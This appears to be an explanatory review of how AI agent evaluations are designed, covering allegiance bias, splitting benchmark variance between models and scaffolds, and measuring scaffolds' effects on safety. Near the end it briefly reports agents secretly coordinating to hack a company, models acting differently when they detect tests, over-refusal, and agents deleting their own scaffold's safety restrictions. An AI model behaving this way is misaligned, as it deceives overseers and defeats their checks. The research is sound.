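Blind scoring matters when a person or another model judges the answers. The experimenter has to remove anything that shows which method produced an answer, such as references to "the other agents". Dragioti and colleagues note that psychotherapy trials can't be double-blind, because therapists know which therapy they are delivering. Prompting researchers can go further by having someone who doesn't know which prompt is new run the final test, but this doesn't undo any unequal tuning done beforehand.

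Replication by an outside team removes the inventors' stake in the result, but the team may have its own bias if it hopes to show that the technique fails. A replication may also fail because the team is inexperienced with the technique. Replicators can reduce both risks by sending their prompts and settings to the inventors before the final run and publishing any objections.

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design a study together and agree on the methods beforehand, so the side whose prediction fails has less reason to reject the result. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* gives the example of the Transparent Psi Project, which brought together believers and sceptics to test extrasensory perception.

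Therapy researchers have run trials of this kind. *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) reports on a trial in which researchers with different allegiances jointly tested three treatments for binge eating disorder at several sites. The differences between treatments did not depend on the site, and two of the three, interpersonal therapy and guided self-help based on CBT, were clearly better than behavioural weight-loss treatment after two years. A joint trial can therefore still find differences between treatments. However, this was a single trial with careful training, and it shows only that allegiance bias can be avoided.

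A pilot trial for social anxiety tried to balance allegiance instead of removing it. According to the protocol, *Comparing systemic therapy and cognitive behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorders*, each therapy would have its own trainers, supervisors and therapists, all equally committed to their method. The researchers later asked the therapists to rate their enthusiasm from 1 to 5. *Integrative systemic and family therapy for social anxiety disorder* reports averages of 3.95 for CBT and 4.10 for the systemic therapy, which suggests the balancing worked.

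A joint trial of prompts would cost far less than either of these. Advocates of debate and advocates of voting would each tune both methods, with the same budget and development questions. Someone outside both camps would then run all four sets of final prompts on new questions. Suppose debate beat voting by 4 points with the debate camp's prompts, but the two methods tied with the voting camp's prompts. The interaction between camp and method would be 4 points. This directly estimates how much the result depends on who did the tuning, although with only two teams it can't separate the effect of belief in a method from that of skill in tuning it. The camps could then exchange prompts, try to improve each other's work, and repeat the test. If the interaction shrank, the weaker prompts had needed more work, and the debate camp's original lead would have been partly a result of tuning.

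## Separating the model's share from the scaffold's

An agent's score comes from a model and a scaffold working together, so even a fair comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A company deciding whether to pay for a better model or build a better scaffold would like a percentage for each. Psychotherapy researchers have wanted similar percentages for decades, but the best-known set was not based on data.

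### Percentages of improvement in therapy

In 1992 the psychologist Michael Lambert published a pie chart that divided patients' improvement among four sources. He attributed 40% to events and strengths outside therapy, 30% to common factors, 15% to expectation or placebo effects, and 15% to specific techniques. Cuijpers and colleagues explain that the figures were his rough impressions from reading the literature, although clinicians often cite them as measurements.

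In 2012 Cuijpers and other colleagues tried to calculate the percentages from trials of supportive counselling. They attributed the improvement in control groups to factors outside therapy (33.3%), the additional improvement with counselling to common factors (49.6%), and any further improvement with a specific therapy to specific techniques (17.1%). They advised great caution, because researchers' allegiance strongly affected the last estimate and most of the trials had a considerable risk of bias. They thought that no meta-analysis, including theirs, could give the true percentages.

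Subtracting in steps also assumes that the contributions don't interact. If a technique works only when the patient trusts the therapist, the subtraction credits the technique with the whole joint effect of technique and trust. Agents are an extreme case, because a coding scaffold can't fix any bugs without a model, and the model needs a scaffold even to open a file. Dividing the score between them therefore doesn't make sense.

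Researchers who study agents usually divide the variance in scores between the model and the scaffold. They ask how much scores change when the model changes, and how much when the scaffold changes. A feature that every scaffold provides, such as a way to run commands, contributes nothing to this variance, even if no agent could work without it.

### Dividing the variance

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent resolves an issue if its change to the code passes the project's hidden tests. The data cover 166 runs, each with its own combination of model and scaffold or a repeat of an earlier one. In plain terms, Bulut's equation is:

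log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), measured in logits. A 50% chance is 0 logits, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. The model term is how far a model is above or below the average model, whatever the scaffold. The scaffold term is how far a scaffold is above or below the average scaffold, whatever the model. The pair term is whatever remains for a particular model and scaffold together. It includes any real interaction between them, but also random variation between runs and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of the scaffold.

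Bulut estimated a variance for each term. Over all 166 runs, the variances were 1.66 for models, 1.19 for scaffolds and 0.29 for model-scaffold pairs, or 53%, 38% and 9% of their total. That total excludes the variance for task difficulty.

These shares are hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds had only one model. Suppose a run pairs a new model with a new scaffold and scores 1 logit above average. The whole logit could be due to the model or to the scaffold. The run provides evidence only about their sum, so the fit splits the credit roughly in proportion to the variances it has estimated for models and scaffolds in general. Most of the 166 runs were like this, or close to it.

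Bulut then repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model. This left 35 runs covering 10 models and 10 scaffolds, with enough overlap to compare them.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| The 35 where models and scaffolds cross | 81% (54 to 93) | 14% (2 to 39) | 5% (2 to 14) |

The second row is better evidence, but its 95% intervals are wide. The interval for scaffolds reaches 39%, so it includes the 38% from the first row. The scaffold term was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11), but with an upper limit that high, the result is far from showing that scaffolds don't matter.

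Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, allows a more precise estimate because more than half of its models ran in several scaffolds. Over 143 runs, the model's share was 88% (82 to 93), the scaffold's was 8% (4 to 14), and the share from the specific pairing of model and scaffold was 4% (2 to 6).

Crossing models with scaffolds solves only part of the problem. Teams choose their models and scaffolds together and may submit only their best combinations, so Bulut does not interpret the effects as causal. The results files can also contain errors. One marked every task as unresolved, although the team had reported a score of 69.6%. Including that run and another faulty one would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67, because a strong model's score of zero looks like a very bad interaction between the model and its scaffold.

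One way to test how much the scaffold matters is to see whether knowing it helps predict the scores of unseen runs. Bulut predicted the scores of 36 SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared elsewhere but never together. These predictions were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 for the average score of the same model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut's predictions were off by 4.1 points and the model averages by 4.9. So knowing the scaffold improved the predictions slightly on Terminal-Bench and not at all on SWE-bench.

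### A small share can be a large effect

A share of 14% sounds minor, but it is a share of a very large total. The scaffold variance in the 35 crossed runs was 0.85, so the standard deviation was √0.85, or 0.92 logits. Moving from an average scaffold to one that is a standard deviation better would raise the chance of success on a 50% task to

1 / (1 + e^−0.92) ≈ 72%

Few prompting techniques produce a gain close to 22 points. The gain would be smaller on other tasks. The success rate would rise from 5% to about 12% on a very hard task and from 95% to about 98% on an easy one, so the average score on a benchmark would rise by less than 22 points. On Terminal-Bench, where the scaffold variance was only 0.22, the same step would raise the success rate on a task from 50% to about 62%.

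The share was small because the models differed so much. Their variance was 5.11, a standard deviation of 2.26 logits, which would raise a 50% task to about 91%. The SWE-bench results cover three years of submissions, and few people choosing an agent today would consider a model from 2023. Suppose that someone compares only current models and their variance is 0.5. With the scaffold and pair variances unchanged, the scaffold's share rises from 14% to 51%:

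0.85 / (0.5 + 0.85 + 0.31) ≈ 0.51

The scaffolds are no better than before, and switching between them has the same effect on the chance of success.

### Experiments that cross models and scaffolds

Several groups ran their own comparisons in 2026 instead of relying on submissions. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised set of 642 coding tasks. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

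| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold hardly affected the first two models, which had little room to improve. Inkling failed almost twice as many tasks in Pi as in OpenCode. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, running every combination three times. The tasks involved calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and using hospital websites. On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. The scaffold's share ranged from 5% for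 calculations to 25% for patient histories.

Much of the difference in scores between scaffolds came from whether the agent delivered an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the proportion of runs with an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 points for the same model. When Wang and colleagues compared only questions that every scaffold had answered, average scores differed by 2 to 6 points in eight of ten cases. A higher overall score could therefore be mistaken for better medical reasoning when the scaffold had mainly got the model to finish and submit an answer.

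Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran a much larger comparison, with eight models and 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in a common scaffold, Terminus-2, and in the scaffold made by the model's own developer. The choice of benchmark accounted for about three quarters of the variance in scores. After allowing for that, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. The models ranged from leading ones to very small ones, which widens the gap between models. The gap between scaffolds is hard to interpret because OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, ran only OpenAI's models, so its estimated effect could be a general advantage or a good fit with those models.

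### The case for large scaffold effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model when the task is long and the models are similarly capable. They collected cases in which the same model scored very differently in different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's scaffold. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 72 to 75% in its developer's. On a small version of the same benchmark, o4-mini's scores in two scaffolds differed by nearly 48 points.

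These cases show that large gaps occur, but not how often, because they were gathered to support the paper's argument. Some of the figures come from companies that sell the products involved, and different teams ran the scaffolds with different budgets.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold could not retry failed actions or shorten a long history. The improved scaffold could do both, and the full scaffold also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

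| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. The full scaffold beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points with every model, which is good evidence that scaffold design can matter a great deal.

The evidence that scaffolds change the ranking of models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that in six of nine comparisons, the model that beat another in one scaffold lost to it in a second. But three equally good models would swap places by chance in about half of such comparisons, or four or five of the nine. Some of the leads were only half a point to two points on 100 tasks.

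### Why the shares disagree

The studies report shares of different totals. Dan and colleagues found that the scaffold explained only 0.29% of the variance in whether each attempt at each task succeeded. Differences between tasks made up 31.7% of that variance, and unexplained variation between attempts made up 65.0%. The model explained only 2.65% and the interaction 0.36%. The model accounts for 80% of the 3.3% that these three explain together, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%, which is much closer to Bulut's result.

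The table compares the studies that can be put on this common basis. The last three rows are recalculated from the published shares or scores, and one row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Pair or interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 10 and 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 and 45 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
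| Dan and colleagues | 3 and 3 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 and 5 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 and 3 | 3% | 88% | 10% |

The scales still differ, since Bulut worked in log-odds and the others in scores, but that can't explain the last row. The choice of models explains much of it. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a public leaderboard, so changing the model produced little variance. In Wang and colleagues' data on the patient-history tasks, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were included, but 1.45 times as much with only three of them.

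The choice of scaffolds matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared a bare scaffold with two increasingly elaborate ones. Dan and colleagues compared three finished products already in use, and such products tend to share the essential features. Neither set is a random sample of scaffolds, and it is hard to say what population one should sample from.

A scaffold can reduce the model's share to almost nothing by doing the work itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Its scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records automatically. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. A revised version left those decisions to the model and checked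 the records against the correct ones. On that version, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Both changes were necessary, because the original scaffold did the models' work and the original scoring gave full marks to fabricated records if they were well formatted.

Some scaffolds suit some models better than others. In Bulut's data, a scaffold from the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o scored 26% in it, compared with 38 to 39% in two others. On Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from their benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17 tasks in Claude Code and 13 in Terminus-2, while Kimi K2.6 solved five in Claude Code and seven in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better in their developers' scaffolds than in Terminus-2, but the six models from other developers that were run in Claude Code did no better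 there on average. Developers may tune a scaffold and a model to each other, although differences of a few tasks could also be luck. Terminus-2 lacks built-in tools for images and web pages, which put it at a disadvantage with every model.

### Equal scores at different costs

Two scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, where it scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that was not significant. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold, so the scaffold's effect on token use also depended on the model. In the medical tests, with the same model and kind of task, the scaffold that used the most tokens typically used 2.6 times as many as the one that used the fewest. The scaffold with the highest score also used the fewest tokens in only three of 20 cases.

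On Harbor-Index, GLM 5.2 solved seven tasks in Claude Code for about $205 and eight in Terminus-2 for about $52. Part of the cost gap may come from the service that hosted the model, which often failed to reuse text it had already processed and charged for it again. Shares of variance in accuracy don't reflect cost, so anyone choosing between scaffolds should analyse it separately.

### Designing a crossed comparison

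The smallest design that can separate the model's share from the scaffold's has two models and two scaffolds, with all four combinations run on the same tasks. This is enough to detect an interaction between model and scaffold, but two scaffolds are far too few to estimate how much scaffolds vary in general. Zhang and colleagues recommend holding the task order, software environment, scoring program, model settings and stopping rules constant.

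The experimenter should choose models and scaffolds that match the decision the experiment is meant to inform. A company deciding between three current models should test only those three, because adding an obsolete one would inflate the model's share. Testing a named scaffold requires a matched control and several models. For public leaderboards, Bulut suggests running every new model in one reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold.

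Each combination of model and scaffold should be run more than once. With single runs, a lucky result looks like a good match between the two. Wang and colleagues ran everything three times, so they could separate luck from a good match. On their data-processing tasks, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between repeated runs accounted for 40% of the variance, more than the model did.

Setting up a scaffold correctly can matter as much as choosing it. Pi and OpenCode would not install on some of the older systems in Dan and colleagues' benchmark until the researchers added missing software. Wang and colleagues had to raise one scaffold's limit on tool use from about 11 steps to 200 so it could complete the tasks. Experimenters should report such changes, since an unreported one could easily determine which scaffold performs best.

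The number of scaffolds to include depends on how close the models are. Hardy and colleagues give a formula for the reliability of a ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a large number of tasks, it is approximately

reliability = *V*_model / (*V*_model + *V*_pair / *n*)

where *V* stands for variance and *n* is the number of scaffolds. Bulut's crossed runs had a model variance of 5.11 and a pair variance of 0.31, so one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.94. If the models are close together, with a variance of 0.5, one scaffold gives only 0.62, and four scaffolds give 0.87.

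### Conclusions that a variance share permits

A variance share applies only to the models, scaffolds and tasks it was calculated from. Bulut's Terminal-Bench result shows that, among the combinations teams submitted, changing the model usually changed the score more than changing the scaffold did. It doesn't mean that 8% of an agent's successes are due to its scaffold, or that a new scaffold can add at most 8%. It also can't predict the share for next year's models, which may be closer together in ability or need less help from a scaffold.

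Someone choosing an agent needs only the score and cost of each combination of model and scaffold, not the share each part contributes. Public leaderboards are a good source of scores. Hardy and colleagues found that nine agent benchmarks ranked the combinations with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but the underlying models with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. So a leaderboard can correctly rank one agent above another and still be poor evidence that the higher-ranked agent has the better model.

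Even a large and well-measured scaffold share doesn't show which part of the scaffold produces the benefit. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold with features they could switch off one at a time, and tested it on 24 tasks on hospital websites. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded 44% of the time with everything on. Its success rate fell by 39 percentage points without automatic summaries of the earlier history, but did not change without the planning tool. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 18% of the time with everything on, and removing either feature reduced this almost to zero. The summaries mattered so much partly because the researchers had set a low limit on the length of the history. The five ready-made scaffolds had much higher limits and summarised the history in only 2 to 5% of runs, so summaries could have contributed very little to the 12% share that Wang and colleagues measured for scaffolds.

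## Measuring a scaffold's effect on safety

Most of the experiments so far counted right answers or completed tasks. Developers also build scaffolds to make a model behave more safely, and a scaffold built for some other purpose may make the model less safe. The same experimental designs apply, but a safety score is harder to interpret than an accuracy score.

The worst harms are rare, which makes a scaffold's effect on them hard to measure. Suppose a scaffold doubles the rate of a serious failure from 0.1% to 0.2%. An experimenter would need about 23,500 trials per arm to detect the change with 80% power, by the earlier formula for two proportions. With that many trials, the two arms would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 percentage points, even though the failure rate had doubled. Researchers therefore mostly measure milder and more common failures, such as biased answers, which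 may be a poor guide to the serious ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and argues that safe behaviour in single agents often fails to carry over to groups. A test for biased answers is unlikely to predict such failures.

A second problem is that a model can get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests by refusing everything. Adding harmless requests helps, but the score then depends on their proportion. In the refusal test that Gringras used, 375 of the 500 requests should have been answered, so a model that never refused would score 75%. The six models in the study averaged 74.5% without a scaffold.

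Safety scores can also reflect general ability. Gringras cites earlier research in which the two were strongly correlated. An incompetent agent can even look safe, because it fails at harmful tasks too. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine agent designs on 450 hazardous and 300 safe tasks for simulated household robots. CoELA carried out the fewest of the hazardous tasks with detailed instructions (16%), but it refused none of them, and the simulator could execute only a third of the steps in its plans.

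To separate caution from incompetence, Yin and colleagues let *θ* be the share of safe tasks an agent completes and *α* the chance that it notices a danger and fails on purpose. If the safe and hazardous tasks are equally difficult, and *θ* and *α* are independent, then for tasks the agent doesn't refuse,

success on hazardous tasks = *θ*(1 − *α*)

Suppose one robot completes 70% of safe tasks and 49% of hazardous ones (*α* = 0.3), and another completes 20% and 18% (*α* = 0.1). The second does less harm now, but it is less cautious and would be more dangerous than the first with an equally good planner. In the real data, for all nine designs, poor planning explained more of the failures on hazardous tasks than caution did.

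Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Gringras cites research in which leading models increasingly distinguished tests from real use. A scaffold can make a question look more or less like a test, so it could change the score without changing how the model behaves in real use.

### Refusing more or discriminating better

Signal detection theory separates a model's willingness to refuse from its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

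*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower *c* means it refuses more of both.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used these measures to test eight kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) on 13 models. The average *c* was 0.553 with prompts that told the model to answer directly and 0.302 with prompts that told it to refuse harmful requests, and all 13 models had a lower *c* with the refusal prompts. Differences in *d*′ between prompts were smaller and less consistent, and clearer instructions did not significantly improve *d*′.

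At the average *d*′ of about 2.37, the change in *c* raises the model's refusal rate from about 74% to 81% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe ones. An experimenter who tested only unsafe requests would report a gain of 7 points, although the model was no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

The labels in this study contain a fair amount of error. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did the first round of classification, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses. The three most capable models answered only 28 to 30 requests each. The study also looked only at replies to requests, and agents that take actions may respond to prompts differently.

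### Six models, four benchmarks, three scaffolds

Gringras tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold gave the model a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could then revise it once. The third was the map-reduce scaffold described earlier.

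| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | Choosing the answer that a short passage supports, or "unknown" if it supports none, instead of a stereotype |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer instead of a common misconception |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Refusing 125 harmful requests and answering 375 harmless ones |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an answer that resists pressure from the user's stated views |

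The experiment produced 62,808 responses from 2,617 questions, six models and four conditions. Gringras kept 60,112 of them and excluded 2,696, mostly because a provider had served a different version of Gemini on the sycophancy questions.

Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main analysis and the equivalence margin before collecting the data. The original sycophancy questions turned out to test knowledge about AI, so Gringras registered a new set in an addendum and kept the old one as a control with no safety content. A program scored the multiple-choice answers. A language model judged the responses to the refusal test, which made up 19% of all responses, after a program had removed traces of the scaffold.

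### Significant, equivalent and harmful

| Condition | Safe responses | Difference from direct (95% interval) | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 133 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 14 |

The effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are statistically significant, but they are also equivalent to zero at the registered margin of 2 points. Each scaffold probably causes a small loss, but one smaller than the size chosen in advance as important. An experiment with about 15,000 responses per condition can detect differences that small.

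The number needed to harm, a measure from medicine, is the average number of queries per additional unsafe response. It is 1 divided by the difference in proportions. For map-reduce the number is 1/0.073, or about 14, and the ends of the interval give about 12 and 16.

This figure makes a small percentage easier to interpret. At one extra failure per 133 queries, a million queries would produce about 7,500 extra failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each failure is. The rare failure that doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% has a number needed to harm of 1,000, so it adds fewer failures, but it could still be far worse if each one is serious.

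The figure of 14 also depends on the mix of questions. Map-reduce produced one additional failure for every 5 questions on TruthfulQA and every 12 on BBQ. It raised the refusal score by 8.4 points and hardly changed the average sycophancy score. If the four benchmarks had equal weight, the average loss would be about 5 points instead of 7.3.

Some of the improvement on the refusal test may only come from models being more willing to answer. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, and Llama 4 refused 83.2% of harmful requests, down from 94.4%. The test has three harmless requests for every harmful one, so a model can easily raise its score by refusing less of everything.

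### Restoring the answer options

The map-reduce scaffold dropped the answer options when it divided a question among its workers. To see how much of the loss this explained, Gringras ran a version that gave every worker the options. The table shows the number of safe responses to 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Share of loss recovered |
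|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost responses, or about 60%. The new version also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may have contributed to the recovery. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the original loss. On a similar set of questions, a chain-of-thought prompt changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points.

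The loss is real in the sense that anyone who uses this scaffold for multiple-choice questions will get worse answers. But the obvious fix is to give the workers the whole question, including the answer options, and the problem could not arise in tasks without such options. The control questions about AI showed no significant loss under map-reduce, but they are a weak test of whether the scaffold lowers ability in general, because most were yes-or-no questions, which a worker can answer without seeing a list of options.

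### The effect of question format

The format experiment described earlier used five models and 220 questions. The table gives Gringras's results for four of its five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

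The format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold did on average. It could also change which model looked safest. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often in multiple-choice form (57.1%, compared with 42.1% for Opus), but Opus resisted it most often in open-ended form (75.0%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2). As noted earlier, part of these differences may come from the scoring.

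The scoring method also affected the results of the main experiment. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras detected refusals by searching for keywords. Replacing the keywords with the registered judge made four of five exploratory findings vanish, reverse or shrink. One of them, about DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests, changed from −14.2 to +3.6 points.

### Opposite effects on different models

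The next table gives each model's score without a scaffold and the change with each scaffold, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the model resisted sycophancy. Gemini has no sycophancy data.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Sycophancy resisted, direct | Sycophancy resisted, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
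| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | | |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Under map-reduce, the losses for GPT-5.2 and Mistral were fairly close to the average of 7.3 points, but the other four models' results were far from it. On the same sycophancy questions, Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, while the average over five models rose by only 0.4. One possible reason is that some models repeated the user's politics or opinions in the questions they wrote for the workers. Models gave sycophantic answers 74.6% of the time when they had done this and 60.3% when they hadn't. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and it doesn't establish that the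 repetition caused the sycophancy.

The multi-agent scaffold also had a small average effect but larger effects on individual benchmarks. It raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points, but lowered accuracy on BBQ from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the 2-point standard for equivalence.

Another experiment suggests that the critic's instructions are a likely source of such effects. Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in what the model was told to check. Emphatic instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, while emphatic instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. Chains with minimal instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points, so the extra calls alone did little. When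 the instructions stressed bias, models answered "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions whose passage gave the answer, up from 9.4%. As in over-refusal, a warning against one error made the models too cautious.

### Limits of the experiment

Gringras built the testing program mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Small decisions about how to word prompts or extract answers could have suited Opus better than the other models. When Opus is excluded from the analysis, the map-reduce effect shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points but remains highly significant, and the other two effects are no longer significant. An independent team would need to rebuild the program with a different model to rule out subtler effects of building it with Opus.

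The scaffolds were also simple. ReAct had no access to the web, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. A configuration error limited the scaffolds to 1,024 output tokens instead of the registered 2,048, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, so the near-zero averages are no evidence about deception or dangerous capabilities.

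### Searching for safer scaffolds

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) reports a much larger effect, an average safety improvement of 79.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and recombined multi-agent scaffolds over 20 generations, starting from seven known designs that included self-consistency and debate. Every scaffold used GPT-4o mini. The search favoured scaffolds that did well on both a test of ability and a set of harmful requests. The researchers ran the search three times, with a different test of ability each time.

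That percentage is relative. The safest starting scaffold, which asks the model to step back and consider general principles, scored 40.8% on safety. The scaffolds chosen from the three searches averaged 73.2%, which is 1.794 times as high, or a gain of 32.4 percentage points.

| Scaffold | Safety | Helpfulness | Ability | Ability of the safest starting scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in the DROP search (reading) | 86.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 71.4 |
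| Chosen in the MMLU search (general knowledge) | 84.4 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| Chosen in the GPQA search (science) | 49.2 | 86.8 | 36.8 | 30.8 |
| Safest in the GPQA search | 95.2 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 30.8 |

The scaffold in the last row scored 95.2% largely because it refused anything outside its field. Rosser and Foerster detected this with the helpfulness test and did not choose it. But of the three scaffolds they did choose, one scored 9 points lower on reading than the safest starting scaffold, and another scored 9 points lower on helpfulness, where the starting scaffold scored 85.2%. The third avoided both losses but gained only 8 points in safety, with overlapping margins of error.

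The starting scores are also uncertain. In another experiment, Rosser and Foerster scored the same harmful requests in reverse, so that unsafe responses earned points. Six of the seven starting scaffolds had safety rates within 8 percentage points of their rates in the first experiment. The seventh, which assigns roles to the agents, gave safe responses 18.0% of the time in the first experiment and 53.6% in the second. If 53.6% is the right starting point, the average improvement is 37% instead of 79.4%.

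Even the lower figure would be a large effect. It is compatible with Gringras's results because Rosser and Foerster searched hundreds of scaffolds for safe ones, whereas Gringras tested three ordinary designs. The search could also add safety instructions to a scaffold, so the gain may not come from having several agents. A matched control would give the same instructions to a single agent.

Later search methods address some of these problems. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a search that rejects safety gains obtained by completing fewer tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent that can rewrite its own scaffold may delete the scaffold's safety restrictions, and recommends keeping safeguards where the agent can't change them.

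### Design and model in household robots

Yin and colleagues concluded that an agent's design affects its safety more than the choice of model does. Averaged over designs, GPT-4 and three open models differed by less than 3 points in how often they refused hazardous tasks or failed on purpose. All four did badly, so we can infer little from this about how a more cautious model would behave.

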